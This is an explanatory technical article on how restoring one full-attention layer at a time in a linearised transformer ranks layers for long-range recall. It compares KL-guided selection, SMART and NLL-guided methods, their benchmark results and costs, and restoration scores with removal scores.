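# Finding the layers that carry long-range recall in a transformer by restoring one layer at a time

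## Recall over long contexts and the layers that can provide it

In-context recall is a language model's ability to produce information that appears earlier in its input. A common test is the passkey task. In *Landmark Attention*, Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023) built long prompts from a few repeated sentences (the grass is green, the sky is blue), inserted a random number between 1 and 50,000, and ended by asking for the pass key. The model can't have learned the number in training, so it has to retrieve it from one place in the input. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, could do this on prompts slightly longer than its training length of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), but failed completely on longer ones.

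Newer models manage the task over tens of thousands of tokens, but each of their layers uses full attention, which requires steeply more computation as the input gets longer. Engineers would like to replace most of these layers with ones that need less computation, keeping full attention only where recall depends on it. One way to find those places is to replace every full-attention layer, then restore the original layers one at a time and measure how much each improves the model. Interpreting the resulting ranking requires knowing what the original layers do and which of those functions their replacements can't perform.

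### The transformer block and full attention

A transformer is a stack of blocks with the same design: 28 of them in Llama-3.2-3B, from Meta, and 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, from Alibaba. For every token the model holds a vector of a few thousand numbers. Each block updates these vectors in two steps:

$$U = X + \mathrm{Mix}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad X_{\text{next}} = U + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(U)).$$

Here $X$ holds the vectors of all the tokens, LN rescales them, Mix is the attention layer, and FFN is the feed-forward part, a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Both steps add to the vector without replacing its old contents. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, in which block 20 can read what block 5 wrote unless some block in between has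 deleted it. The additive design also makes layer swapping practical, because the blocks above a replaced attention layer still receive a vector of the right size, though perhaps not the right contents.

In a transformer, only attention moves information from one position to another. Without it, the model could predict each token only from the one directly before it. So an attention layer, or a substitute for one, must carry the pass key from the middle of a document to the end.

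Full attention in its usual form goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. From each token's vector the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values at all positions up to $t$:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

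where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the function that produces them is the softmax. The exponential matters for recall. Suppose the input has 10,000 tokens and one key scores 12 points above all the others, which tie. Its weight is $e^{12}/(e^{12}+9{,}999)$, about 94%, so a single token out of ten thousand supplies nearly the whole output. Apart from the position information that models build into queries and keys, nothing in the sum favours near tokens over far ones.

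Each attention layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. A retrieval head is one that attends to the earlier token the model is about to copy.

Full attention compares every token with every earlier token, so the work grows with the square of the input length, and the model has to store the keys and values of everything it has read. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, compared Qwen3-1.7B with a hybrid version that kept full attention in a quarter of its layers. The hybrid read a 256K-token prompt 2.8 times as fast. At 512K tokens, only the original ran out of memory on a single GPU.

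### Substitute layers and their limits

A sliding-window layer uses the usual attention formula, but each token attends only to the last $w$ tokens. Trained models put a great deal of attention on the first few tokens of the input, whatever those tokens are, because they absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes how models fail catastrophically once the window slides past these tokens, and how keeping the first four tokens visible at all times fixes this.

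A pass key outside the window is out of that layer's reach, but the network may still be able to retrieve it. A token 4,000 positions after the pass key can copy it into its own residual stream, and one layer up, a token another 4,000 positions later can copy it from there. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe this relay for a model with 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, and multiply the two numbers to get a theoretical span of about 131,000 tokens at the last layer. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) points out that the architecture only makes this relay possible, and that whether a trained model uses it and how much information is preserved are empirical questions.

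In Mistral, stacking sliding-window layers adds almost no retrieval range. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) locates the retrieval limit of the first version of Mistral 7B between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens, which is one window rather than the thirty-two its layers could reach in theory. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues mathematically that each hop dilutes the information and that residual connections make the contribution of distant tokens decay exponentially, so the effective reach stays at around one window however deep the stack. The relay can still matter in hybrids, where a full-attention layer can cover the long distance in a single step and the window layers below and above it can do the short hops.

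Linear attention takes a different route. It drops the exponential, and without it the sum can be regrouped:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t) = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

The layer stores one matrix $S_t$ instead of the individual keys and values. It adds to the matrix at every token and reads from it by multiplying it by the query. With vectors of length 128, a common size, the matrix has 16,384 entries per head, regardless of context length. Full attention stores about 33.5 million numbers per head at 131,072 tokens.

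That saving also makes recall less accurate. Reading with a query returns the sum of all stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If the keys are mutually perpendicular, only the right value comes back, but a 128-dimensional space can hold only 128 mutually perpendicular directions. A long document has thousands of tokens, so each read also returns parts of the wrong values, with no exponential to suppress them.

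Designers have tried to manage the limited space better. Lightning Attention multiplies the old matrix by a fixed factor below one before each addition. At a factor of 0.999, something written 5,000 tokens ago survives at 0.7% of its strength. Mamba-2, the best-known state-space layer, computes the factor afresh from each token, so it can hold on to some stretches of text and let others fade, and gated linear attention (GLA) does the same with a separate factor for each dimension. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) goes further:

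$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

The factor in brackets removes what the matrix already holds under the current key before the last term writes the new value. With $\beta_t = 1$ and a key of length one, reading with that key immediately afterwards returns exactly $v_t$. GDN therefore wastes less of its matrix than plain linear attention, though the matrix still has a fixed size.

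In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied small hybrid models that alternate full-attention layers with efficient-attention layers. At inference, they limited one type of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens and measured how well the model predicted long documents. Limiting the full-attention layers severely damaged prediction in every hybrid, while limiting the efficient layers changed little. This was true even when the efficient layers were GDN or Mamba-2, which have no window and so might be expected to contribute to long-range recall.

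This is good evidence that full attention carries long-range retrieval in such models, but it may not apply in the same way to converted models. Qiao and colleagues trained their hybrids from scratch, at about 0.2 billion parameters, so the full-attention layers learned retrieval from the start. A converted model starts from a network in which every layer had full attention, and any of those layers could have learned retrieval.

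### Distillation, KL divergence and next-token loss

Replacing the layers of a trained model breaks it, at least at first, because the remaining parts learned to work with the old layers. Engineers repair it by distillation, which trains the altered model (the student) to imitate the original (the teacher).

In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) train the student in two stages. The student's linear layers start with the teacher's query, key, value and output weights. In the first stage, they train only these layers, on 100 million tokens of ordinary text, each to reproduce the teacher's vectors at the same depth. In the second stage, they train the whole student on 600 million tokens to match the teacher's predictions.

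The measure of that match is the KL divergence. At every position a language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $r$ for the student's; then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}.$$

Suppose the answer to a passkey prompt begins with the digit 7. A teacher that retrieves the number assigns probability 0.90 to 7, 0.05 to 3 and 0.05 to everything else combined. A student that fails to retrieve it assigns 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 to the same three outcomes. The KL divergence is $0.90\ln 9 + 0.05\ln 0.5 + 0.05\ln 0.0625$, or about 1.80, compared with zero for a student that matches the teacher's probabilities exactly.

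Next-token loss, which models minimise in their original training, is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next. Here it is $-\ln 0.10 = 2.30$ for the student and $-\ln 0.90 = 0.11$ for the teacher. The student's loss does not depend on the teacher's predictions. This student does badly on both next-token loss and KL divergence, but the two measures differ when the text takes a turn that the teacher did not expect either. A student that copies the teacher's mistake perfectly then has a KL divergence of zero and a high next-token loss.

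### What conversion does to recall

Passkey prompts are needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which one piece of information is buried in a long distractor text and the model must report it at the end. Strong models now pass the simple versions almost perfectly. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a benchmark of 13 synthetic tasks of adjustable length and difficulty. Eight are needle tests, some with many decoy needles or several needles to report at once. The others include following a chain of variable assignments, counting frequent words, and answering questions about one document among many. The FDA benchmark tests whether a model can extract stated facts from filings with the US Food and Drug Administration, and SWDE tests the same skill on web pages.

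Li and colleagues replaced all the full attention in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with GDN. After the full distillation, on 700 million tokens of text, the students had lost almost all of their teachers' recall. The Llama student scored 0.04 on RULER, compared with 0.89 for its teacher, and the Qwen student scored 0.12, compared with 0.92.

Commonsense tests do not measure long-range recall. Their questions are short and cover everyday situations and school science, so the model can answer them from knowledge in its weights instead of from distant text. When Li and colleagues built hybrids with anywhere from one full-attention layer to all but one, RULER scores rose steadily with the number of full-attention layers, while a single one was enough to bring commonsense scores near the teacher's. Sliding windows produced a similar result. A student whose layers could read just 16 tokens back still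 did well on commonsense questions, but its RULER score depended heavily on the window size. Earlier reports that conversion loses almost no performance relied largely on short tests like these, and short inputs are also where linear attention saves least.

Recall depends on the positions of the full-attention layers as well as their number. The table gives RULER scores from Li and colleagues' experiments. The models in the two middle columns have the same number of full-attention layers (7 of 28 in Llama and 9 of 36 in Qwen) and received the same training afterwards.

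| Model | Fully converted | 25% full attention, evenly spaced | 25% full attention, chosen by restoring one layer at a time | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Using more evenly spaced layers can lower recall scores. Going from 9 to 12 evenly spaced layers in Qwen lowered its RULER score from 0.69 to 0.65 and its FDA score from 0.63 to 0.37. The two spacings select different layers, and the 12-layer one apparently misses some layers important for recall that the 9-layer one happened to include.

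Lan and colleagues found the same contrast in Qwen3-1.7B. They compared five ways of choosing which 7 of its 28 layers kept full attention, with GLA in the rest. Average commonsense accuracy stayed between 62.3% and 63.3%, but average accuracy on recall tasks, including FDA and SWDE, ranged from 53.1% to 68.5%. The original model averaged 67.9% on the recall tasks. Anyone who checks only the usual short benchmarks could therefore easily miss a bad choice of layers.

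Simple needle tests can miss damage as well. Li and colleagues' Qwen hybrid from the table, which scores visibly below its teacher on RULER, still found a single needle in 99.4% of cases at 65,536 tokens. A gap appeared only at 131,072 tokens, where the hybrid scored 68% and the teacher 95%.

Trying every combination is infeasible because there are about 94 million ways to pick 9 layers out of 36, and each candidate would need its own distillation before anyone could judge it fairly. Scoring the layers one at a time takes only 36 trials. Engineers first want to use the scores to decide which layers a hybrid should keep, given a budget of $K$ full-attention layers. A second question is which layers the original model uses to find the pass key. One ranking may not answer both questions, because a layer may be worth keeping in a hybrid if the substitute does badly at that depth or if the rest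 of the altered network depends on it. Neither reason requires that the original model did its retrieval there.

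## How restoring one layer produces a score

The number behind the ranking is the difference between two losses. Write $L(\varnothing)$ for the loss of the fully converted network. Put the original layers in some set $S$ back, keep substitutes everywhere else, and write $L(S)$ for the loss of the resulting model. Then

$$v(S) = L(\varnothing) - L(S)$$

is the fall in loss that comes from restoring $S$. The restoration score of layer $l$ is $v(\{l\})$, the fall when that layer comes back alone.

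An engineer who can keep only $K$ full-attention layers would ideally measure $v(S)$ for every set of $K$ layers and choose the set with the highest value. Measuring every set is impractical, so selection methods use restoration scores instead, which give $v$ only for single layers. The definition also leaves open the type of substitute, any retraining between the restoration and the measurement, the loss, and the text. Published methods differ on all of these, so a restoration score for layer 20 means little unless they are specified.

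In this leave-one-out test, the engineer leaves one layer out of the conversion, so a 36-layer network has one full-attention layer and 35 substitutes. Elsewhere, the term usually means removing one layer from the intact model, which keeps its other 35 full-attention layers, and the result is a removal score. Li and colleagues' notation for the restored model, $\mathcal{M}^{(-\ell)}_{\text{all-linear}}$, can also be misread, because a minus sign in that position normally means "without layer $\ell$", whereas this model has full attention only at layer $\ell$.

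There is another minus sign in their formula for a layer's importance:

$$\mathcal{I}(\ell) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathcal{M}^{(-\ell)}_{\text{all-linear}}, x\right)\right].$$

The quantity $v(\{\ell\})$ is the restored model's average KL divergence from the teacher on text $\mathcal{D}$, with the sign flipped so that higher is better. Subtracting the baseline $L(\varnothing)$ gives $\mathcal{I}(\ell) = v(\{\ell\}) - L(\varnothing)$. The baseline is the same for every layer, so both quantities rank the layers the same way.

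### KL-guided selection, step by step

Li and colleagues presented their method, KL-guided layer selection, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It runs as follows.

1. Convert every layer and distil the result in the two stages described earlier: hidden-state alignment on 100 million tokens, then training on KL divergence on 600 million. This gives the fully converted network. The gates of its linear layers have no counterpart among the teacher's weights, so they start at random.
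2. For each layer $\ell$, make a copy of that network and put the teacher's layer $\ell$ back. A 36-layer model needs 36 copies, which can train in parallel.
3. Align the hidden states of each copy with the teacher's again, on 100 million tokens.
4. Distil each copy on KL divergence again, on 600 million tokens.
5. Measure each copy's KL divergence on held-out text from the same corpus, a large collection of web pages called DCLM.
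6. Keep full attention in the $K$ layers with the best scores, use linear attention in the rest, and distil this hybrid. Its linear layers can start from the versions aligned in step 1, so it needs only the 600-million-token stage.

The alignment stage minimises the squared distance between the teacher's and the student's vectors after each attention step, summed over the layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}} = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{T}\left\| U^{(\ell)}_{\text{teacher}} - U^{(\ell)}_{\text{student}} \right\|^2,$$

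where $T$ is the number of tokens. In the KL stage the loss has an extra parameter, the temperature $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\left(\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\text{teacher}}_t/\tau)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z^{\text{student}}_t/\tau)\right).$$

Here $z_t$ holds the raw scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary KL divergence. A higher temperature flattens both distributions. With $\tau = 2$, for example, teacher probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for three tokens become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. This gives the student a stronger training signal from tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

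Steps 3 and 4 use the most compute, and they affect what the score means. Before the score is measured, the other 35 layers train on 700 million tokens, which lets them adapt to the restored layer. The restored layer can presumably change too, since the KL stage trains all the student's parameters. Li and colleagues also describe restoring the whole block. If they do, the teacher's feed-forward part returns along with its attention, and some of the score could come from undoing the first distillation's changes to the feed-forward part.

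### A four-layer example

In this example with invented numbers, a model has four layers, and full conversion leaves it with a KL divergence of 0.80 from its teacher. An engineer restores each layer in turn, retrains, and gets the losses below.

| Layer restored | KL divergence $L$ | Restoration score $v$ | $\mathcal{I}$ in Li and colleagues' notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
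| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.06 | −0.74 |

The ranking is 2, 3, 1, 4. With a budget of two, the engineer keeps full attention in layers 2 and 3.

The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret than their order, because each restored model has had a second round of distillation and the fully converted network has had only one. Suppose another 700 million tokens would have brought the fully converted network from 0.80 down to 0.76 with no layer restored. Then 0.04 of every score comes from the extra training, and the layers themselves account for 0.06, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.02. The order and the differences between layers stay the same, but the ratio of layer 2's score to layer 4's rises from about six to more than fifteen.

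The table also doesn't contain $v(\{2,3\})$, the value of the pair the engineer is about to build. If layers 2 and 3 do much the same job, restoring both might bring the loss to 0.43, hardly better than restoring layer 2 alone. The algorithm would still choose both, because it takes the two layers with the best individual scores.

### SMART and the compressed attention layer

Yang, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2025) used a similar score several months earlier in *Zebra-Llama*. They wanted to build hybrids that need very little memory, so they kept none of the original attention layers. They replaced some with Mamba-2 layers and the rest with multi-head latent attention (MLA). An MLA layer stores a short vector for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. It can still read every earlier token directly, but the compression loses some information.

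They first build two complete conversions of the same transformer, one all Mamba-2 and one all MLA, and train every layer in both to reproduce the output of the original layer at the same depth. Then they move one MLA layer at a time into the all-Mamba-2 model. The sensitivity score of layer $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathrm{KL}\left[p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\theta}\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\theta'_i}\right] \Big),$$

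where each $p$ is a distribution over the next token at step $t$, $\theta$ is the all-Mamba-2 model, and $\theta'_i$ is the same model with MLA at layer $i$. The first term doesn't depend on $i$. So this has the form of $v(\{i\})$, with the baseline written out.

The score $s_i$ only approximates the effect of restoring layer $i$, because the inserted layer is itself an approximation of the original. A low $s_i$ may mean that full attention matters little at that depth, or that the compression lost what the original layer did. The model also isn't trained between the swap and the measurement, so its other layers can't adjust to the inserted one. At that stage, the all-Mamba-2 model has been through only layer-by-layer alignment, without any end-to-end distillation.

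SMART (Sensitivity Measure-Aware Replacement of Transformer layers) refers to both this score and a rule for choosing layers. The rule spaces the chosen layers across the network's depth instead of simply taking the highest-scoring ones.

### Switching off the window in one layer

When the substitute is a sliding window, training can be skipped because a window layer can use the original weights unchanged. *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts a window of 2,048 tokens on all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, keeps the first ten tokens of the input always visible, and then lifts the window in one layer at a time. An automated research system called FARS came up with the idea, designed and ran the experiments, analysed the results and wrote the paper. The human authors reviewed it, made small edits, and confirmed that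 the reported results came from code that had actually run.

NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, the same quantity as next-token loss. Tang and colleagues compute it only on the tokens of a known correct answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a long prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

The score of a layer is

$$\Delta_\ell = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}(\text{window at layer } \ell) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}(\text{full attention at layer } \ell),$$

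with a window on all the other layers in both terms. They describe $\Delta_\ell$ as the degradation when a layer uses a window instead of full attention, which sounds like a removal score. But with every other layer windowed too, the first term is simply the loss of the fully converted network. So $\Delta_\ell$ is $v(\{\ell\})$ with answer-token loss in place of KL divergence.

This score is quite different from the KL-guided one because the window applies only to the prompt. Once the model starts on the answer, every layer uses full attention again, both in scoring and in later use, so the answer tokens can attend directly to the whole prompt in all 36 layers. Lifting the window in layer 15 therefore mainly changes how far the prompt's own tokens can attend within the prompt. If the original model retrieves a pass key in layer 15 while writing the answer, that retrieval adds little to layer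 15's score, because the window never restricted it.

Tang and colleagues averaged the scores over 64 examples with prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. They kept full attention in the nine layers with the highest averages and tested this hybrid on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, here about 24,000 tokens each. The hybrid answered 64.6% correctly. A model with nine full-attention layers at regular intervals got 54.2%, one with eighteen at regular intervals got 65.0%, and the original model got 73.0%. Tang and colleagues took the figures for regular placement from an earlier project whose protocol they followed. With 500 questions, the margin of error is a little over four points on each percentage and around six on the ten-point difference between the two nine-layer models. The gain over regular placement is therefore probably real, but the evidence comes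 from one model and one benchmark.

The individual scores behind this gain are tiny. Layer 15 has the highest, and removing its window lowers the answer loss by 0.011, which raises the probability of a typical answer token by about 1%.

### How well KL-guided selection works

Li and colleagues used RULER to compare their selection with even spacing and with their own version of SMART, which swaps a global attention layer into an otherwise linear network and then applies the spacing rule. All the hybrids had GDN in their other layers and received the same amount of distillation.

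| Share of layers with full attention | Llama-3.2-3B: KL-guided | Even spacing | SMART | Qwen2.5-3B: KL-guided | Even spacing | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.573 | 0.459 | 0.448 | 0.662 | 0.441 | 0.409 |
| 25% | 0.754 | 0.461 | 0.627 | 0.863 | 0.690 | 0.640 |
| 33% | 0.812 | 0.572 | 0.560 | 0.873 | 0.646 | 0.813 |
| 50% | 0.862 | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.906 | 0.803 | 0.819 |

KL-guided selection scores highest in every row, by a wide margin when the budget is small. In both models it does better with a quarter of the layers than even spacing does with half. SMART's results are erratic. At 25% it scores clearly above even spacing in Llama but below it in Qwen, and in Llama its score falls when the budget grows from 25% to 33%. We can't tell from this comparison why KL-guided selection does better than SMART, because the two differ both in the retraining before the measurement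 and in the rule for choosing a set of layers from the scores.

The advantage depends on model size, though not in a simple way. With 25% full attention, a hybrid made from Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.541 with KL-guided selection, 0.510 with SMART and 0.478 with even spacing, all far below the teacher's 0.874. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores in the same order were 0.858, 0.816 and 0.736, and the teacher scored 0.945.

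KL-guided selection generally did better than even spacing on other recall tests too, except for Qwen on SQuADv2. At 25% full attention, the Llama hybrid extracted 75% of the facts in the FDA test with KL-guided selection and 40% with even spacing, and the Qwen hybrid extracted 76% and 63%. On SQuADv2, which asks questions about a short passage, the two methods were about level for Qwen at 25% (13.4 and 13.3 on a scale of 100), and even spacing was ahead at 12.5% and 50%. Li and colleagues say that SQuADv2 follows the same trend as the other benchmarks, which is true for Llama but not for Qwen. However, Qwen's SQuADv2 scores are all so low that they may reflect a problem with answer format more than with recall.

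Other groups have since tried the method on Qwen3 models, with less impressive results. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested several layer choices in their own conversion procedure for Qwen3-1.7B, using needle-in-a-haystack tests at lengths from 8K to 256K tokens. At 8K, the model with KL-guided layers found 85.7% of the needles, and the model with evenly spaced layers found 78.1%. Even spacing did better from 64K upwards, with 50.9% against 44.3% at 256K. Their own selection method, which swaps a single layer of the intact model, beat both at every length. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they used the same training for each layer choice, so the comparison deserves some weight.

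### Where the chosen layers lie

The selected layers cluster. In Li and colleagues' ranking for Qwen2.5-3B, the nine best layers, numbered from 0, are 5, 17, 19, 20, 21, 22, 25, 32 and 33. A budget of twelve adds layers 3, 4 and 31, so that most of the set falls into three groups, 3–5, 19–22 and 31–33. In Llama-3.2-3B the best seven are 2, 5, 8, 12, 13, 14 and 15. When the budget grows to half the network, the selection includes every layer from 12 to 18, with a few more towards either end.

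To check that this isn't chance, Li and colleagues counted the pairs of neighbouring layers in each selected set. A random set of $K$ layers out of $L$ contains $K(K-1)/L$ such pairs on average. Qwen's best nine layers contain four pairs, compared with two expected by chance, and its best twelve contain seven, compared with 3.7. Llama's best seven contain three, compared with 1.5. But when half of Llama's layers are selected, they contain six pairs, compared with 6.5 expected by chance, so the clustering in Llama is fairly weak.

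Other restoration-type scores give different profiles. In Yang and colleagues' example, which uses Llama-3.2-1B, the earliest and latest layers are the most sensitive and the middle layers tend to matter least, nearly the reverse of the pattern in the 3B model. Tang and colleagues kept nine layers in Qwen3-4B (1, 3, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 21 and 34), most of them in the first half of the network. These studies used different models, substitutes and losses, so it isn't possible to say which of these changed the profile.

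In *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran KL-guided selection on two sizes of Qwen3, both with 28 layers, using three kinds of linear attention as the substitute. Layers 16, 19, 20 and 21 are the top four in all six rankings, so the seven-layer sets differ only in the other three layers. Lan and colleagues trained hybrids with each set and compared them with even spacing on RULER, scored here from 0 to 100. The results still differed widely from set to set.

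| Model and substitute | Seven layers chosen by KL-guided selection | RULER, KL-guided | RULER, even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GDN | 6, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | 56.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GLA | 8, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 24 | 53.3 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Lightning | 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 25 | 43.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GDN | 6, 11, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21 | 71.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GLA | 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24 | 50.9 | 61.3 |
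| Qwen3-1.7B, Lightning | 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24 | 47.6 | 60.4 |

The three sets with full attention in at least one of the first sixteen layers beat even spacing, and the other three lose to it. This could be a coincidence, since there are only six cases and the substitute changes along with the set. But Chen and colleagues found something similar when they confined evenly spaced attention layers to the second half of Qwen3-1.7B, which lowered the share of needles found at 8K from 78.1% to 42.5%. Li and colleagues' own selections, which did so well on RULER, also include early layers at the 25% budget (layer 5 in Qwen, and 2, 5 and 8 in Llama).

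It seems that layers 16 to 22 of Qwen3 score high when restored one at a time, but that a hybrid also needs some full attention in lower layers. A ranking of single layers can reflect this only if an early layer ranks high enough to be selected.

### What the scores cost

Published figures for the number of training tokens KL-guided selection uses differ by a factor of about four. Li and colleagues report 5 to 6 billion, compared with 50 billion for PostNAS, a search method. Lan and colleagues list 20 billion for KL-guided selection, and Chen and colleagues list 25 billion.

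The larger figures follow from the algorithm as Li and colleagues wrote it, which requires 700 million tokens of retraining for each restored layer. For the 28-layer Qwen3 models that Lan and colleagues used, this comes to 19.6 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues give their figure for a 3-billion-parameter hybrid, and the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B would require 25.2 billion. The first conversion and the final distillation add a little over a billion tokens in either case.

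Getting down to 5 or 6 billion requires a shortcut, most likely early stopping. Li and colleagues recomputed the top $K$ layers every 50 steps during the 4,550-step KL stage and found that the set settles early. In Llama, six of the seven places had settled by step 750, and from step 1,200 every set differed from the final one by at most one layer. In Qwen, eight of the nine places had settled by step 1,900. They propose stopping once the last ten sets largely agree and at most two candidates remain for the last place. On these runs, that rule would have saved 58% of the KL stage for Qwen and 74% for Llama.

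With those stopping points, a selection for Llama would take 4.4 billion tokens, or 7.2 billion if each copy also repeats the alignment stage. The corresponding figures for Qwen are 9.0 and 12.6 billion. So 5 to 6 billion is a fair estimate for Llama with early stopping, but too low for Qwen, which Li and colleagues used for the comparison with PostNAS. Anyone planning to run the algorithm as published should expect to use 20 to 25 billion tokens.

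Lan and colleagues measured 1,072 GPU hours for KL-guided selection on Qwen3-1.7B. Their own method, which learns a gate for every layer at once instead of restoring layers one at a time, took 2.1 hours. In the November paper, they report that its successor takes between 0.72 and 3.57 GPU hours on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and that KL-guided selection takes 560 to 854 times as many.

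Restoration scores take far less compute to produce without retraining. Tang and colleagues need one forward pass for the baseline and one for each layer, so 37 passes for each of their 64 examples, and no gradients. This takes about 15 minutes on four GPUs, or one GPU hour, and they estimate that the faster hybrid saves that much GPU time after about 1,350 requests with prompts of 24,000 tokens. Even with only 16 examples, a quarter of the calibration data, seven of the nine chosen layers were the same and accuracy on LongMemEval was 62.2%. SMART's scoring pass also takes little compute, but it requires two fully converted and aligned models first.

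The compute required has also limited testing of the KL-guided scores on larger models. Lan and colleagues did not run the method on Qwen3-8B or a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model because it would have taken too much compute. The largest model for which Li and colleagues report results has 7 billion parameters.

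## Why restoring a layer and removing it give different rankings

A restoration score describes a layer in a network whose other layers are all substitutes. Engineers can also start from the intact model and replace one layer there. Write $N$ for the set of all layers. The removal score of layer $l$ is

$$r(l) = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{l\}) = L(N\setminus\{l\}) - L(N),$$

which is the rise in loss when layer $l$ alone loses its full attention. With KL divergence as the loss, $L(N)$ is zero, because the intact model is the teacher. The removal score is then just the altered model's divergence from the teacher.

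Both scores compare a network that has full attention at layer $l$ with one that doesn't. The other layers are all substitutes when a layer is restored and all original when one is removed, and this difference is enough to reverse a ranking.

### Two toy networks

A two-layer network might have a loss of 3.0 when both layers are substitutes and 2.0 when both have full attention. If finding a pass key takes two steps, one per layer, and both steps need full attention, restoring only one layer leaves the loss at 3.0, so each restoration score is 0. Converting one layer of the intact network to a substitute raises the loss from 2.0 to 3.0, so each removal score is 1.

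Now suppose that each layer can find the pass key by itself. Restoring either one lowers the loss to 2.0, and converting only one doesn't raise the loss, because the other can still find the pass key.

| Layers with full attention | Loss if both layers are needed | Loss if either layer suffices |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| one of the two | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| both | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Restoration score of each layer** | 0 | 1 |
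| **Removal score of each layer** | 1 | 0 |

Restoring a layer tests whether it is enough to bring back long-range recall in an altered network, while removing it tests whether an intact network needs it for that recall. Using only restoration, we would conclude that neither layer matters in the two-step network, and using only removal, we would conclude the same about the network with duplicates.

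Neither score shows which layer the intact model relies on for a function. In the network with duplicates, the intact model might always use the pass key retrieved by layer 1 and never the one retrieved by layer 2. Both layers would still get a restoration score of 1 and a removal score of 0.

With only two layers, restoration and removal always rank the layers the same way, even when their scores differ, because $r(1) - r(2) = v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$. Only a larger network can reverse the order. Combining the two toy networks gives a four-layer model in which layers 1 and 2 must work together on one kind of text, while layers 3 and 4 can each handle another kind alone. If each pair accounts for one point of loss, the restoration scores are 0, 0, 1, 1 and the removal scores are 1, 1, 0, 0, so the rankings are opposite even without measurement error.

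### Patching activations in two directions

Interpretability researchers know this asymmetry from activation patching, in which they copy activations (the vectors a model computes on the way to its answer) from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the technique in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with prompts such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves a component's output on the Colosseum prompt, then uses it to replace the same component's output on the Louvre prompt. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about the landmark.

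Activations can be copied in either direction. Denoising copies them from a clean run, where the model behaves as usual, into a run on a corrupted prompt to find which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Their examples, an AND gate and an OR gate, behave just like the two toy networks. Denoising one input of the AND gate has no effect, and neither does noising one input of the OR gate.

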